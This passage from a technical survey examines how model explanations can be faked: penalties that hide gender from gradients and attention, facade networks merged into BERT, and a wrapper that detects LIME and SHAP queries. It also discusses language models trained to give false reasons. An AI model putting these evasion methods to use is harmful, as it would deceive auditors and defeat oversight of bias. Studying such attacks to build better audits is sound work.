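Dimanov and colleagues argue that fine-tuning flattened the slopes but that the networks still used the sensitive feature. Their main evidence is a comparison with networks that couldn't learn anything from the feature because it was held constant for everyone during training. If the modified networks had stopped using the feature, they should have been no more accurate than these. With five hidden layers, the modified networks were about as accurate as the originals and clearly more accurate than the constant-feature networks.

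That would be good evidence if the networks differed only in whether they used the feature. But the modified networks also had extra training with a penalty, which could have improved their accuracy for other reasons. The appendix to the workshop version suggests that it did. In the deeper networks, the originals were no more accurate than the constant-feature networks, and the modified networks beat both. The originals had full access to the feature and were no more accurate for it, so the feature probably doesn't explain the modified networks' advantage. Dimanov and colleagues suggest there that the penalty could act as a regulariser, which helps a network perform better on new data. In the conference version, they instead take the growing advantage over constant-feature networks as a sign that deeper networks extract more information from the sensitive feature. The results in the appendix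 fit the regulariser explanation better.

Another experiment on Adult supports the same conclusion. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) deleted sex and other features they had identified as sources of unfairness, then retrained the network. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.9%. If gender contributes so little to accuracy, a network that does much worse without it was probably trained badly.

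The second piece of evidence is a set of partial dependence plots. To make one, Dimanov and colleagues set the sensitive feature to the same value for everyone, average the model's outputs, and repeat this for other values. For the step function above, the plot would rise from 0.2 to 0.8, showing the dependence. They conclude from their plots that the model "can change significantly with respect to the target attribute". But the plot would also change if fine-tuning had removed the dependence. A substantial gap between the two genders after fine-tuning would be evidence that it hid the dependence, but they don't quantify that gap.

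The plots show averages, so they can hide effects that cancel out. If switching gender raises the probability by 0.3 for half the applicants and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest, the plot is flat. The result also depends on the data used for the averaging. Baniecki and Biecek describe an attack on a model of heart-attack risk in which changing three other features in the data could hide the contribution of sex or make it look suspicious.

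The attribution results are some evidence against hiding. SHAP should detect a step that the gradient misses. If half the background data have each gender, the Shapley value for an applicant with $x = 1$ in the step example is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, a large score. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0 would give 0.6. Yet after fine-tuning, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME all ranked gender near the bottom for almost everyone, though the penalty targeted none of them. Dimanov and colleagues estimated the SHAP values from gradients at points between real records, so the estimate could have missed a very narrow step. A simpler explanation is that the networks came to depend less on gender.

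A more direct test is to switch each person's gender, leave everything else alone, and see how much the output moves. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, built this switch into the training. They replaced the gradient penalty with

$$\alpha\, \big| f(x \mid \text{sex} = 1) - f(x \mid \text{sex} = 0) \big|$$

A step can't satisfy this penalty, because the penalty measures the step's full height. Using it to fine-tune a network with one hidden layer on the Adult dataset eliminated the network's dependence on sex. Accuracy on test data didn't change, and over 98.5% of the network's predictions matched the original's. The gap in demographic parity fell only slightly, from 0.193 to 0.184.

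This network's low score for sex was correct, but its accuracy and disparity were almost the same as the original's. Dimanov and colleagues' networks could therefore have had low scores and remained unfair without using the sensitive feature. Begley and colleagues' result doesn't prove that this happened, because the penalty and the networks were different.

### Unfair without using gender

Dimanov and colleagues also illustrate hidden unfairness with a model that ignores the sensitive feature. In the workshop version, the model's output for five applicants, one woman and four men, depends only on a second feature. The woman deserves the good outcome but doesn't get it. Two of the men deserve it and get it, and the other two neither deserve it nor get it. Equal opportunity and accuracy are therefore both 0% for women and 100% for men. The good outcome goes to none of the women and half of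 the men, and adding more deserving men like the first two would push the men's share towards 100%.

Every attribution method should give gender a score of zero here, because changing the woman's gender wouldn't change her result. That score is correct, but an auditor would be wrong to take it as proof that the model is fair. With the step function, by contrast, the near-zero gradient itself misleads the auditor about what the model does.

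In real data, the unfairness can come from proxies, features that reveal the sensitive one. The "relationship" column in Adult includes the values "husband" and "wife", so a network can mostly infer sex without the column for it. When Begley and colleagues removed their network's dependence on sex, the contributions of relationship and marital status to the disparity rose. They measured this with a version of the Shapley value that divides the demographic parity gap, rather than a prediction, among the features. The scores have to add up to the gap, so shifting credit from one feature to another can't make the total unfairness look smaller.

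Wang and colleagues used the same gradient penalty to try to make models fairer. They argue that it reduces or even eliminates the sensitive feature's influence, and they also apply it to proxies for that feature. They judge success partly by comparing SHAP attributions for similar people in different groups. That comparison is weak evidence, since the penalty can lower attributions without removing the influence. But measures based only on the networks' decisions, such as demographic parity, also improved somewhat, which a change in the attributions alone wouldn't explain.

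The remedy reduced accuracy by an average of 1.8 points across nine datasets. Deleting the same features and retraining reduced it by only 0.8 points, and also rules out any hidden use of those features.

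## A second network merged into a language model

Fine-tuning can change what a network relies on, so it is hard to tell whether Dimanov and colleagues' networks hid gender or stopped using it. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, avoided this problem by leaving the original network unchanged. They trained a smaller network, which they call a facade, to have misleading gradients but almost no effect on predictions, and added its outputs to those of the original. The original was BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to tasks such as classifying reviews. In preliminary experiments, they also tried fine-tuning alone, as Heo and colleagues did with image networks, but this noticeably reduced accuracy on text.

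### Training and attaching the facade

A language model represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers, and gradient-based attributions for text use the gradient with respect to those numbers. Wang and colleagues score word $i$ by

$$a_i = \frac{|\nabla_{x_i} \mathcal{L} \cdot x_i|}{\sum_j |\nabla_{x_j} \mathcal{L} \cdot x_j|}$$

Here $x_i$ is the word's embedding and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, computed as if the model's own prediction were the right answer. The score is the absolute value of gradient times input, scaled so that the scores in a text add up to 1.

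The facade reads the same texts as BERT and has the same set of outputs. Its training minimises

$$-\lambda \sum_{j \in A} a_j - H$$

where $A$ is the set of words that should look important and $H$ is the entropy of the facade's probabilities, which is highest when every class is equally likely. With $\lambda$ set to 1,000, the first term dominates. One version of the facade targeted the first word of the text. The other targeted stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of".

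On their own, the facades gave the target words at least 94.8% of the gradient attribution in every task. They were nearly useless as classifiers, with accuracies of 48.5% and 56.9% on a two-class sentiment task.

The developer merges the two networks by placing them side by side in every layer. Both process the text in parallel, with no information passing between them, and the last layer adds their outputs. The merged model has the same dimensions as BERT-large, a standard larger version of BERT, and runs on ordinary BERT-large code, so its shape alone would give an auditor no reason for suspicion.

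### Small outputs with steep slopes

The facade can't work by adding the same function to every logit. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that such a shift leaves the gradient of the loss unchanged, and these attributions use that gradient.

Wang and colleagues don't discuss this, but one can derive from their formulas what the facade must do instead. With two classes, let $D$ be BERT's logit for the predicted class minus its logit for the other class, and let $\delta$ be the same difference for the facade. If $P$ is the merged network's probability for the predicted class, its loss gradient is

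$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -(1 - P)\,(\nabla D + \nabla \delta)$$

A common shift would make $\delta$ zero everywhere. To change the attributions while preserving the predictions, the facade needs a $\delta$ that is small at real texts but changes steeply around them. The factor $1 - P$ is the same for every word, so it drops out of $a_i$.

For example, suppose a review contains only the words "the" and "superb", and BERT's gradient times input is 1 for "the" and 4 for "superb". The attributions are then 20% and 80%. If a facade with $\delta = 0.01$ has a gradient times input of 45 for "the" and 0 for "superb", adding it makes the totals 46 and 4, so the attributions change to 92% and 8%. If $D$ was 3, the probability of a positive review rises only from 95.26% to 95.30%.

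This is easier with text than with many other kinds of data. Words are discrete, so real texts are isolated points, and the developer can choose the whole gradient at such points by Anders and colleagues' theorem.

A fast ripple in the loss also has a steep slope despite its small height, but SmoothGrad averages that slope away. In most of the tests, the facade fooled SmoothGrad nearly as often as it fooled the plain gradient, so the facade's slopes must usually persist across the range of noise that SmoothGrad adds.

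Because $a_j$ is a share, the training objective rewards the facade for concentrating its gradient on the right words, but doesn't directly reward it for having a large gradient. This is a weakness because the facade's gradient must also be large enough to outweigh BERT's in the merged network.

### Results on four tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the facades on four tasks. In the sentiment task, the model classifies a review as positive or negative. In the inference task, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In question answering, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. In the last task, it predicts from a biography whether the person is a surgeon or a physician.

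The table shows the percentage of texts in which the word with the highest attribution was one of the facade's target words, before and after the merger.

| Task and target | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, first word | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Inference, first word | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Questions, first word | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
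| Biographies, first word | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |
| Sentiment, stop words | 13.9 → 97.2 | 12.5 → 95.5 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| Inference, stop words | 5.1 → 79.2 | 4.9 → 72.1 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| Questions, stop words | 12.1 → 40.8 | 12.8 → 40.3 | 7.9 → 13.6 |
| Biographies, stop words | 2.9 → 87.9 | 1.9 → 78.9 | 2.9 → 6.7 |

Integrated Gradients scores changed little, probably because they add up to a change in the output and the facade has little effect on the output.

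Fidelity was 99% on sentiment and 98% on inference. Accuracy on those two tasks and on the biographies changed by at most half a percentage point. Since BERT's own weights still produce nearly all of the output, the new attributions clearly misrepresent how the merged network reaches its predictions. This evidence is more direct than the deletion test Heo and colleagues needed for their fine-tuned image network.

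The facades did worse on question answering, where the first word received an average of 11.4% of the gradient attribution, compared with 75.0% on inference. The stop-word facade also reduced the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 77.0% to 73.4%, so Wang and colleagues' general statement that the method doesn't hurt accuracy is too strong here.

They don't explain why this task was harder. The facade alone gave the first word 94.8% of the attribution, so its training had worked, but most of the effect disappeared after the merger. The facade's gradient may have been too small next to BERT's. Another possible reason is that an answer can start at any word in the passage, so the model chooses among many outputs rather than two or three. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of those outputs' gradients, and the weighting depends on their probabilities. The probabilities are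 nearly equal when the facade is trained but not in the merged network, so merging changes the weighting.

The method also worked on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. With the first-word facade, the first word had the highest gradient attribution in 81.2% of reviews, up from 2.1%.

### Gender pronouns in biographies

Wang and colleagues used the biographies to test whether a facade could hide bias. They kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, which made gender a strong clue to profession. They then merged the classifier with the stop-word facade they had already trained for sentiment analysis. A developer could therefore reuse one facade on several models.

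The average gradient attribution of a gender pronoun, such as "he" or "her", fell from 0.017 to 0.006. With SmoothGrad it fell from 0.017 to 0.007, but with Integrated Gradients it rose from 0.021 to 0.023. Accuracy fell from 95.85% to 95.53%, which is one more mistake on the 313 validation biographies.

The plain gradient did not show the bias very clearly even in the original classifier, where it gave pronouns only 15% more attribution than the average word. The facade changed this to 56% less. Integrated Gradients gave pronouns 43% more before the merger and 54% more afterwards, so an auditor using it would still have seen the stronger sign of bias. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how much the classifier depended on gender, such as by swapping the pronouns and counting how many predictions changed.

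It is a little odd that the pronouns' attribution fell. The stop-word list came from NLTK, a software library whose standard English list includes "he", "she" and "her", so a facade trained on that list should raise their attribution along with that of the other stop words. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they removed the pronouns from the list or whether the facade concentrated attribution on other words.

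### Input reduction and HotFlip

The facade also misled two techniques that use gradients to choose which words to change. One of them, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest attribution as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining words are supposed to be the important ones.

With the stop-word facade, the share of stop words in the reduced texts rose from 21.7% to 61.5% on sentiment and from 16.0% to 63.1% on inference. More than a quarter of the reduced reviews contained only stop words, up from 4.8%. Keeping three candidate reductions at each step of the search instead of one raised that proportion to about half. On question answering, the share of stop words rose only from 24.2% to 28.1%.

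The merged network gives the same prediction for these leftover words, but that doesn't mean the words caused the original prediction. A sentiment classifier must label every text positive or negative, even one that says only "of the", so the label will often match by chance.

HotFlip replaces words one at a time until the prediction changes, starting where the gradient is largest. If the gradient identifies important words, a few replacements should be enough. On the original sentiment classifier, one replacement was enough for 31.7% of the reviews. With the first-word facade, HotFlip usually replaced the first word first, and 31.4% of the reviews needed two replacements. The stop-word facade had a larger effect because HotFlip replaced stop words before the words that mattered to the prediction.

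### Flattening BERT's own gradients

Wang and colleagues also tried making BERT's gradients easier to outweigh. Before the merger, they fine-tuned BERT for one pass through the training data with the loss

$$3\,\mathcal{L} + \sum_j |\nabla_{x_j} \mathcal{L} \cdot x_j|$$

The added term penalises the gradient at every word. On the sentiment task, it raised the first word's average share of the gradient attribution from 67.8% in the ordinary merged network to 91.1%. On the inference task, a stop word had the highest gradient attribution in 94.0% of examples, up from 79.2%. HotFlip now needed an average of 6.6 replacements on sentiment and 5.5 on inference when the facade targeted stop words.

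Integrated Gradients attributions changed the most. On sentiment, they ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of reviews, compared with 2.8% without the fine-tuning. On inference, the figure rose only from 2.5% to 5.6%. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the original on both tasks.

But this version changes BERT, and the facade's main advantage was that it left BERT unchanged. The penalty treats all words alike, so there is no obvious reason it would shift BERT's reliance from one word to another, but Wang and colleagues didn't check whether it did.

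### Evidence from later models

Methods such as LIME and SHAP query the model's outputs, so the facade should hardly affect them. Wang and colleagues were unsure whether one model could fool both these methods and gradient-based ones. *Tamp-X* (2022) reports fooling both by tampering with the activations, or internal signals, of text classifiers. The tampered classifiers almost always made the same decisions as the originals, but both kinds of explanation became unreliable. The tampered classifiers were also harder to attack with adversarial inputs.

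No published experiment appears to alter a current large language model to falsify its feature attributions. The nearest demonstration on a newer kind of model is *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, which manipulated CLIP's explanation maps in a targeted way without changing its predictions. CLIP matches images with captions and doesn't write text.

The facade construction doesn't depend on BERT's size, so nothing obvious would stop a developer from trying it on a bigger model. But the behaviour of a model that writes text would be harder to preserve. If the merged network and the original agreed on 99% of next words, independently at each step, they would produce the same 100-word answer only about 37% of the time. Many of the answers that differed might be just as good, but an auditor with both models would see the difference.

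In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied models that give false reasons in words, which is a different form of deception. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions about cases with ten named fields. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. A third of the copies also learned to justify their decisions with a false rule based on entirely different fields.

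Another language model played the auditor. It saw ten of a copy's decisions and had to predict the rest. For the copies that gave false reasons, the results were:

| What the auditor saw besides the ten decisions | Predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% |
| The copy's own explanations | 73.1% |
| Gradient attributions | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a related method | 78.7% |

The auditor did slightly worse with the explanations and slightly better with the attributions. When it used relevance patching, it named the fields from the false rule no more often than chance. Training a model to give false reasons therefore didn't also falsify its attributions. But Zhong and colleagues didn't train any of the copies to have misleading gradients, so the result is only weak evidence about what would happen if a developer did. Their attributions used the difference between the "yes" and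 "no" logits, which would cancel a shift common to both but wouldn't protect against a facade.

Even the modest benefit may depend on how Zhong and colleagues trained the copies. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) planted behaviours in 61 small language models using seven training techniques, and found that the technique strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could detect the behaviour. Behaviours mixed into a model's normal training were often harder to detect than those added afterwards by fine-tuning, the method Zhong and colleagues used to add their rules.

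Attributions for large language models can also be badly wrong when nobody has tampered with the model. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in irrelevant text and asked a language model, usually Llama-2-7B, to repeat it. Only the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question should have mattered. Existing attribution methods gave irrelevant words more than half of the total score even in short prompts, and over 90% in prompts of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods did little better than giving every token the same score.

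Much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and to words such as "the", "is" and "of". The stop-word facade highlights the same kind of words, so an auditor who saw stop words at the top of an attribution for a long prompt would have little reason to suspect a facade.

Testing the attributions for accuracy might not settle the matter either. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out a flaw in two existing tests, which use the attribution scores to decide how many words of the prompt to keep. If a method gives higher scores on average, the tests may keep more words, and the method may then do better without being any better at identifying the important ones.

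## Training attention weights to ignore the words that matter

A merged facade falsifies gradients, which an auditor has to compute separately. Most language models also produce word scores, called attention weights, while making a prediction, and many people have read them as attributions.

Attention condenses a text into a summary. The model holds a representation $h_i$, a list of numbers, for each word $i$, and gives it a weight $\alpha_i$. The weights come from a softmax, so they add up to 1. The classifier then works from the weighted sum

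$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

Older models had one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. Transformers such as BERT have attention in every layer, in several parallel copies called heads.

Attention weights look like a ready-made attribution because the model already computes one for each word, and a word with a weight of zero drops out of the weighted sum. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, cite an audit of occupation classifiers that used the attention on words such as "she" as evidence of gender bias. They then trained models that would pass this kind of audit while still using gender.

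### A penalty on forbidden words

The developer lists the forbidden words, such as pronouns and titles, and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - a)$$

Here $a$ is the total attention on forbidden words in a text. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.69 when $a$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $a$ is 0.01. For models with several heads, Pruthi and colleagues either averaged the penalty over the heads or applied it to the head with the most attention on forbidden words, in case an auditor inspected the heads one by one.

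They tested the penalty on four tasks. The first was the surgeon-or-physician task, again on biographies in which gender was a strong clue. In the second, the network identified a person's gender from a biography, with labels based entirely on the pronouns. In the third, they added a random Wikipedia sentence to each film review and forbade every word of the original review, leaving only the irrelevant sentence. The fourth was to predict graduate admissions from reference letters, with the applicant's rank and percentile forbidden.

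The table gives the results for a recurrent network that reads in both directions, with $\lambda = 0.1$. All figures are percentages, and the first column is for a network trained without the forbidden words.

| Task | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised | Forbidden attention, ordinary | Forbidden attention, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 93.3 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 0.08 |
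| Gender | 63.3 | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | < 0.000001 |
| Sentiment | 49.1 | 76.9 | 60.6 | 77.7 | 0.04 |
| Letters | 74.7 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

On the occupation task, attention on gender words fell almost to zero, but the network stayed 3.1 points more accurate than one that never saw those words. Dimanov and colleagues made a similar comparison, but it was inconclusive because their penalty might have improved accuracy for other reasons. The gender task rules out that explanation because only the pronouns determine the labels, so a network that scores 100% must be using them.

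On the sentiment task, the penalty reduced accuracy by 16 points to 60.6%, not far above guessing. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the network was too small to classify the review well while keeping the attention weights on it low. But BERT's accuracy only fell from 90.8% to 90.7%, while the highest attention that any head gave the review fell from 96.2% to less than 0.01%.

They call sentiment the only exception, but the recurrent network had little success on the letters either. With $\lambda = 0.1$, its attention to the rank and percentile barely changed. With $\lambda = 1$, that attention fell below 0.01%, but accuracy dropped to 74.2%, slightly worse than without the rank and percentile, so the network may have stopped using them.

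### How the words still reach the prediction

In a recurrent network, each word's representation also depends on its neighbours. Given "She practises medicine", the network can copy the gender of "she" into the representation of "practises" before the attention layer combines the words. The classifier can then get the gender from "practises" without attending to "she". To test for this, Pruthi and colleagues set the penalised gender classifier's attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. It still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly.

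They also trained a simpler model that applies attention directly to word embeddings, so words can't exchange information first. Zeroing the attention on pronouns reduced this model's accuracy to about 50%, so it had still been using the pronouns, with larger embeddings compensating for their tiny attention weights.

For example, suppose that each embedding has two entries. The first determines the word's attention, and the classifier reads the second. A text contains "she" and nine neutral words with embeddings of (0, 0):

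| | Embedding of "she" | Attention on "she" | Contribution to the second entry of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | (2.2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.50 × 2 = 1 |
| Penalised model | (−2.4, 100) | 0.01 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |

The classifier receives the same number and makes the same prediction, but an auditor sees attention of 1% instead of 50%. In the real model with $\lambda = 1$, attention on the pronouns fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.2%. Pruthi and colleagues found that the pronouns' embeddings grew considerably during training in the simpler model but not in the recurrent network, which could move the information to other words. Multiplying each attention weight by the size of the word's representation would therefore expose the manipulation only in the simpler model.

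Pruthi and colleagues tried to stop BERT from copying information between forbidden and permitted words by letting words attend only to their own group at every layer. Only the special token that BERT uses for classification could attend to both groups. On the occupation task, that token's average attention on gender words still fell from 13.9% to 0.01%, with accuracy unchanged at 97.2%. Pruthi and colleagues don't trace how the gender information got through. An ordinary BERT has no such barrier, so it should be easier to manipulate.

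The penalty also worked on tasks that turn one sequence into another, where attention is supposed to show which input item produced each output item. When the network had to swap the two items in every pair, attention on the correct item fell from 94.5% to 0.03%, but accuracy only fell from 100% to 99.8%. Across these tasks, networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different workarounds. Some shifted attention one or two places away from the correct item, while others put it all on the first position.

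Performance fell more on translation from English to German. Reducing the attention on the matching English words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 24.4 to 20.6. A network without attention scored 14.9.

### The human study

Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether the altered attention would deceive people. They compared their method with the one in *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), which trains a network to keep the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible.

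The participants were three graduate students who knew nothing about the research. They read 50 biographies for each of three versions of a recurrent occupation classifier, with words highlighted according to that version's attention. For each biography, they said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions.

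| Attention | Predictions judged to depend on gender | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's method | 0% | 1.00 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' penalty | 0% | 2.67 |

All three networks were about 96% accurate, which they could achieve only by using gender. The students agreed almost perfectly with one another about which predictions depended on gender.

The ratings differ because the two methods reward different attention patterns. Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss rewards a large KL divergence from the original attention. If the original weights on three words are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is greatest when all the attention goes to the third word, which originally had the least. In the biographies, this usually meant highlighting a single uninformative word. Pruthi and colleagues' penalty depends only on the total attention to the forbidden words,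 so the network can keep highlighting sensible words such as "medicine".

The study was very small. Each student gave only one rating per network, so the gap between 3.00 and 2.67 amounts to one student choosing one point lower. The study also included no network that really ignored gender, so it can't show whether the students could have told an accurate explanation from a false one.

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, ran a larger experiment, with 200 participants, and also found that deceptive explanations of text classifiers could fool people. They altered Grad-CAM explanations rather than attention.

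### Was attention ever an explanation?

The dispute began with *Attention is not Explanation*, in which Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that nobody had manipulated. They argued that attention should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the attention should change the prediction. Neither held consistently for recurrent networks. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, compared with about 0.65 for a model without recurrence. Jain and Wallace suggest that recurrence is the problem, because attention applies to representations that already mix several words.

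For each text, Jain and Wallace then searched for alternative attention weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. For one negative review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. They argued that the two words couldn't both be responsible for the prediction, so explaining it by highlighting the words with the most attention is misleading. Exceptions included hospital records of diabetic patients, where a few words determined the prediction and changing the attention did change it.

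Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no network had produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted them by hand, separately for each text. With 179 words in an average review, many combinations unsurprisingly give the same output. Some of the tasks also didn't need attention. On one set of news articles, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

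They therefore trained complete networks to produce different attention. For film reviews, one such network matched the original's F1 score (0.906 against 0.902), while its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.693. Trained networks could therefore produce alternative attention, but it was less extreme than the attention Jain and Wallace had inserted by hand.

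Wiegreffe and Pinter also fed attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. This network scored 0.905 on film reviews with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to have different attention. The original weights must have contained information about which words were useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can give a plausible explanation of a prediction, but not necessarily a faithful one, which would describe how the model reached that prediction.

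Pruthi and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to an audit because their networks produce the misleading weights themselves on new texts, the developer chooses which words to hide, and the hidden words clearly matter in the gender task. The experiment doesn't show whether attention is informative after ordinary training. Even if it is, an auditor would have to know that the developer trained the model in the ordinary way before relying on its attention weights.

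*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposed resolving the dispute by replacing attention-based explanations with gradients and other input attributions, which researchers designed to measure importance. This is sensible advice when no one has manipulated the model, but it offers little protection against a developer who can also falsify gradients.

### Where the question stands in 2025 and 2026

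Researchers still disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In 2023, the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* judged the dispute unlikely to end soon, and in May 2026 *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* described the explanatory value of attention as disputed. But researchers now more often test attention by intervening in the model. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that looking at the weights alone can't establish what caused a prediction.

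Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry report the most encouraging results in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025). They confirmed that averaging attention over all heads works badly for some language models. They then removed random parts of the input in 2,000 training examples, measured how the probability of the model's answer changed, and used these measurements to learn how much weight to give each head. On new texts, the weighted attention predicted the effect of removing words about as well as methods that need dozens of extra model runs per text.

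So attention can contain good evidence about a model nobody has tampered with. But if a developer has pushed the attention on "she" close to zero in every head, reweighting the heads can't reliably recover that evidence. Deleting "she" from the text and rerunning the model would still reveal the word's effect.

*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why ordinary training can make attention informative, though its proof covers only a one-layer model and defines importance by how often words occur in the data. The attention penalty changes the training objective, so an auditor cannot rely on a result like this for a manipulated model.

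Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, found that a word's representation had become a mixture of several words by the middle layers of a transformer. When they shuffled the word embeddings or added noise to the attention scores, the attention maps still looked linguistically sensible. A sensible-looking map is therefore poor evidence that the model is using the highlighted words.

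In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised small language models' attention to punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" by 16–24%. This did not consistently improve the models' predictions, and Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is largely descriptive. However, they confirmed the increase only for words five positions back, while the predictions that failed to improve involved words much further away.

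In other models, attention clearly does affect the output. In *AtPatch*, Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied an image transformer trained to misclassify any digit with a certain pattern on it. Blocking attention to the pattern left only 3 of 100 misclassifications, whereas blocking attention to another part of the image left 99.3 on average. Their tool detects unusually high attention to such patterns, and to race or gender, and reduces it while the model runs. It would detect little in a model whose developer had already trained the attention on gender words down to almost nothing.

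Attention rollout, which Sarpong and Commey list as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information from each word spreads. This could reveal that the representation of "practises" had picked up gender information from "she" in an earlier layer. But rollout ignores the size of the representations, so it would miss a forbidden word with a tiny weight and a very large representation.

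## A wrapper that recognises LIME and SHAP queries

LIME and KernelSHAP use neither gradients nor attention weights, so most of the manipulations above have little effect on them. But both methods have to run the model on artificial inputs, and a developer who can tell those inputs from real ones can send them to a different model. Slack and colleagues built a scaffold that does this. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, compare it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

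### Two models and a detector

The scaffold contains a biased model $f$, which makes the real decisions, and an innocuous model $\psi$, which ignores the sensitive feature. A detector looks at each input and judges whether it is a real record. The wrapper $e$ then follows one rule:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector judges } x \text{ to be real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

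Slack and colleagues tested this on three datasets, using a one-line rule as $f$ each time. On COMPAS, it predicted a high risk of reoffending for every African-American defendant and a low risk for everyone else. On Communities and Crime, which describes 1,994 US communities, it predicted violent crime from the white share of the population. On German credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, it rated men as good customers and women as bad ones.

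The innocuous models were just as simple. For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, Slack and colleagues added a column of random zeros and ones as the foil feature, and $\psi$ returned its value. In a second version, they added two random columns, and $\psi$ returned 1 when exactly one of them was 1. For German credit, $\psi$'s output depended on the loan rate as a percentage of income.

The researchers trained the detector on real records and on copies altered the way the explainer would alter them. They labelled each record as real or artificial, counting any copy that matched a real record as real. The detector was a random forest, a standard classifier, with 100 trees.

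For LIME, they used the same kind of noisy copies as in their comparison with real COMPAS records. For SHAP, they replaced the values of some randomly chosen features with those of a background record. The background records were the centres of ten clusters in the data.

Such copies contain clues that a detector can learn. A copy with added noise might list 2.4 previous arrests. In an example from Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, SHAP combines the size of a large house with a very low price.

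The developer needs only a sample of real data and knowledge of how the explainer makes its queries. The detector doesn't use the internals of $f$, so $f$ can be any kind of model.

### How the credit moves from race to the foil

The arithmetic is easiest to see with two features, race $r$ and a foil $u$. Let $f = r$ and $\psi = u$, and let SHAP replace every missing feature with 0. Suppose that the detector recognises every artificial input. For an applicant with $r = u = 1$, SHAP needs four outputs:

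| Known features | Input $(r, u)$ | Output of $f$ alone | Output of the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Race | (1, 0) | 1 | 0, from $\psi$ |
| Foil | (0, 1) | 0 | 1, from $\psi$ |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 | 1, from $f$ |

The Shapley formula gives $f$ alone an attribution of $(1, 0)$, which is correct. For the wrapper, it gives

$$\phi_r = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0, \qquad \phi_u = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 1$$

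The attribution has moved from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, although $f$ still decides the applicant's case.

This works so well because $f$ and $\psi$ happen to agree about the applicant. For another applicant, with $r = 1$, $u = 0$ and a third feature $a = 1$, the foil $u$ is 0 in both the record and the background, so $\psi$ returns 0 for every artificial query. But SHAP also uses the model's output for the real record, which comes from $f$ and is 1. The output therefore stays at 0 until both $r$ and $a$ are set to the applicant's values, then jumps to 1.

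$r$ comes after $a$ in half of the possible orders and before it in the other half, so each gets ½ and the foil gets nothing. Race has lost half of its credit but is still tied for the largest attribution.

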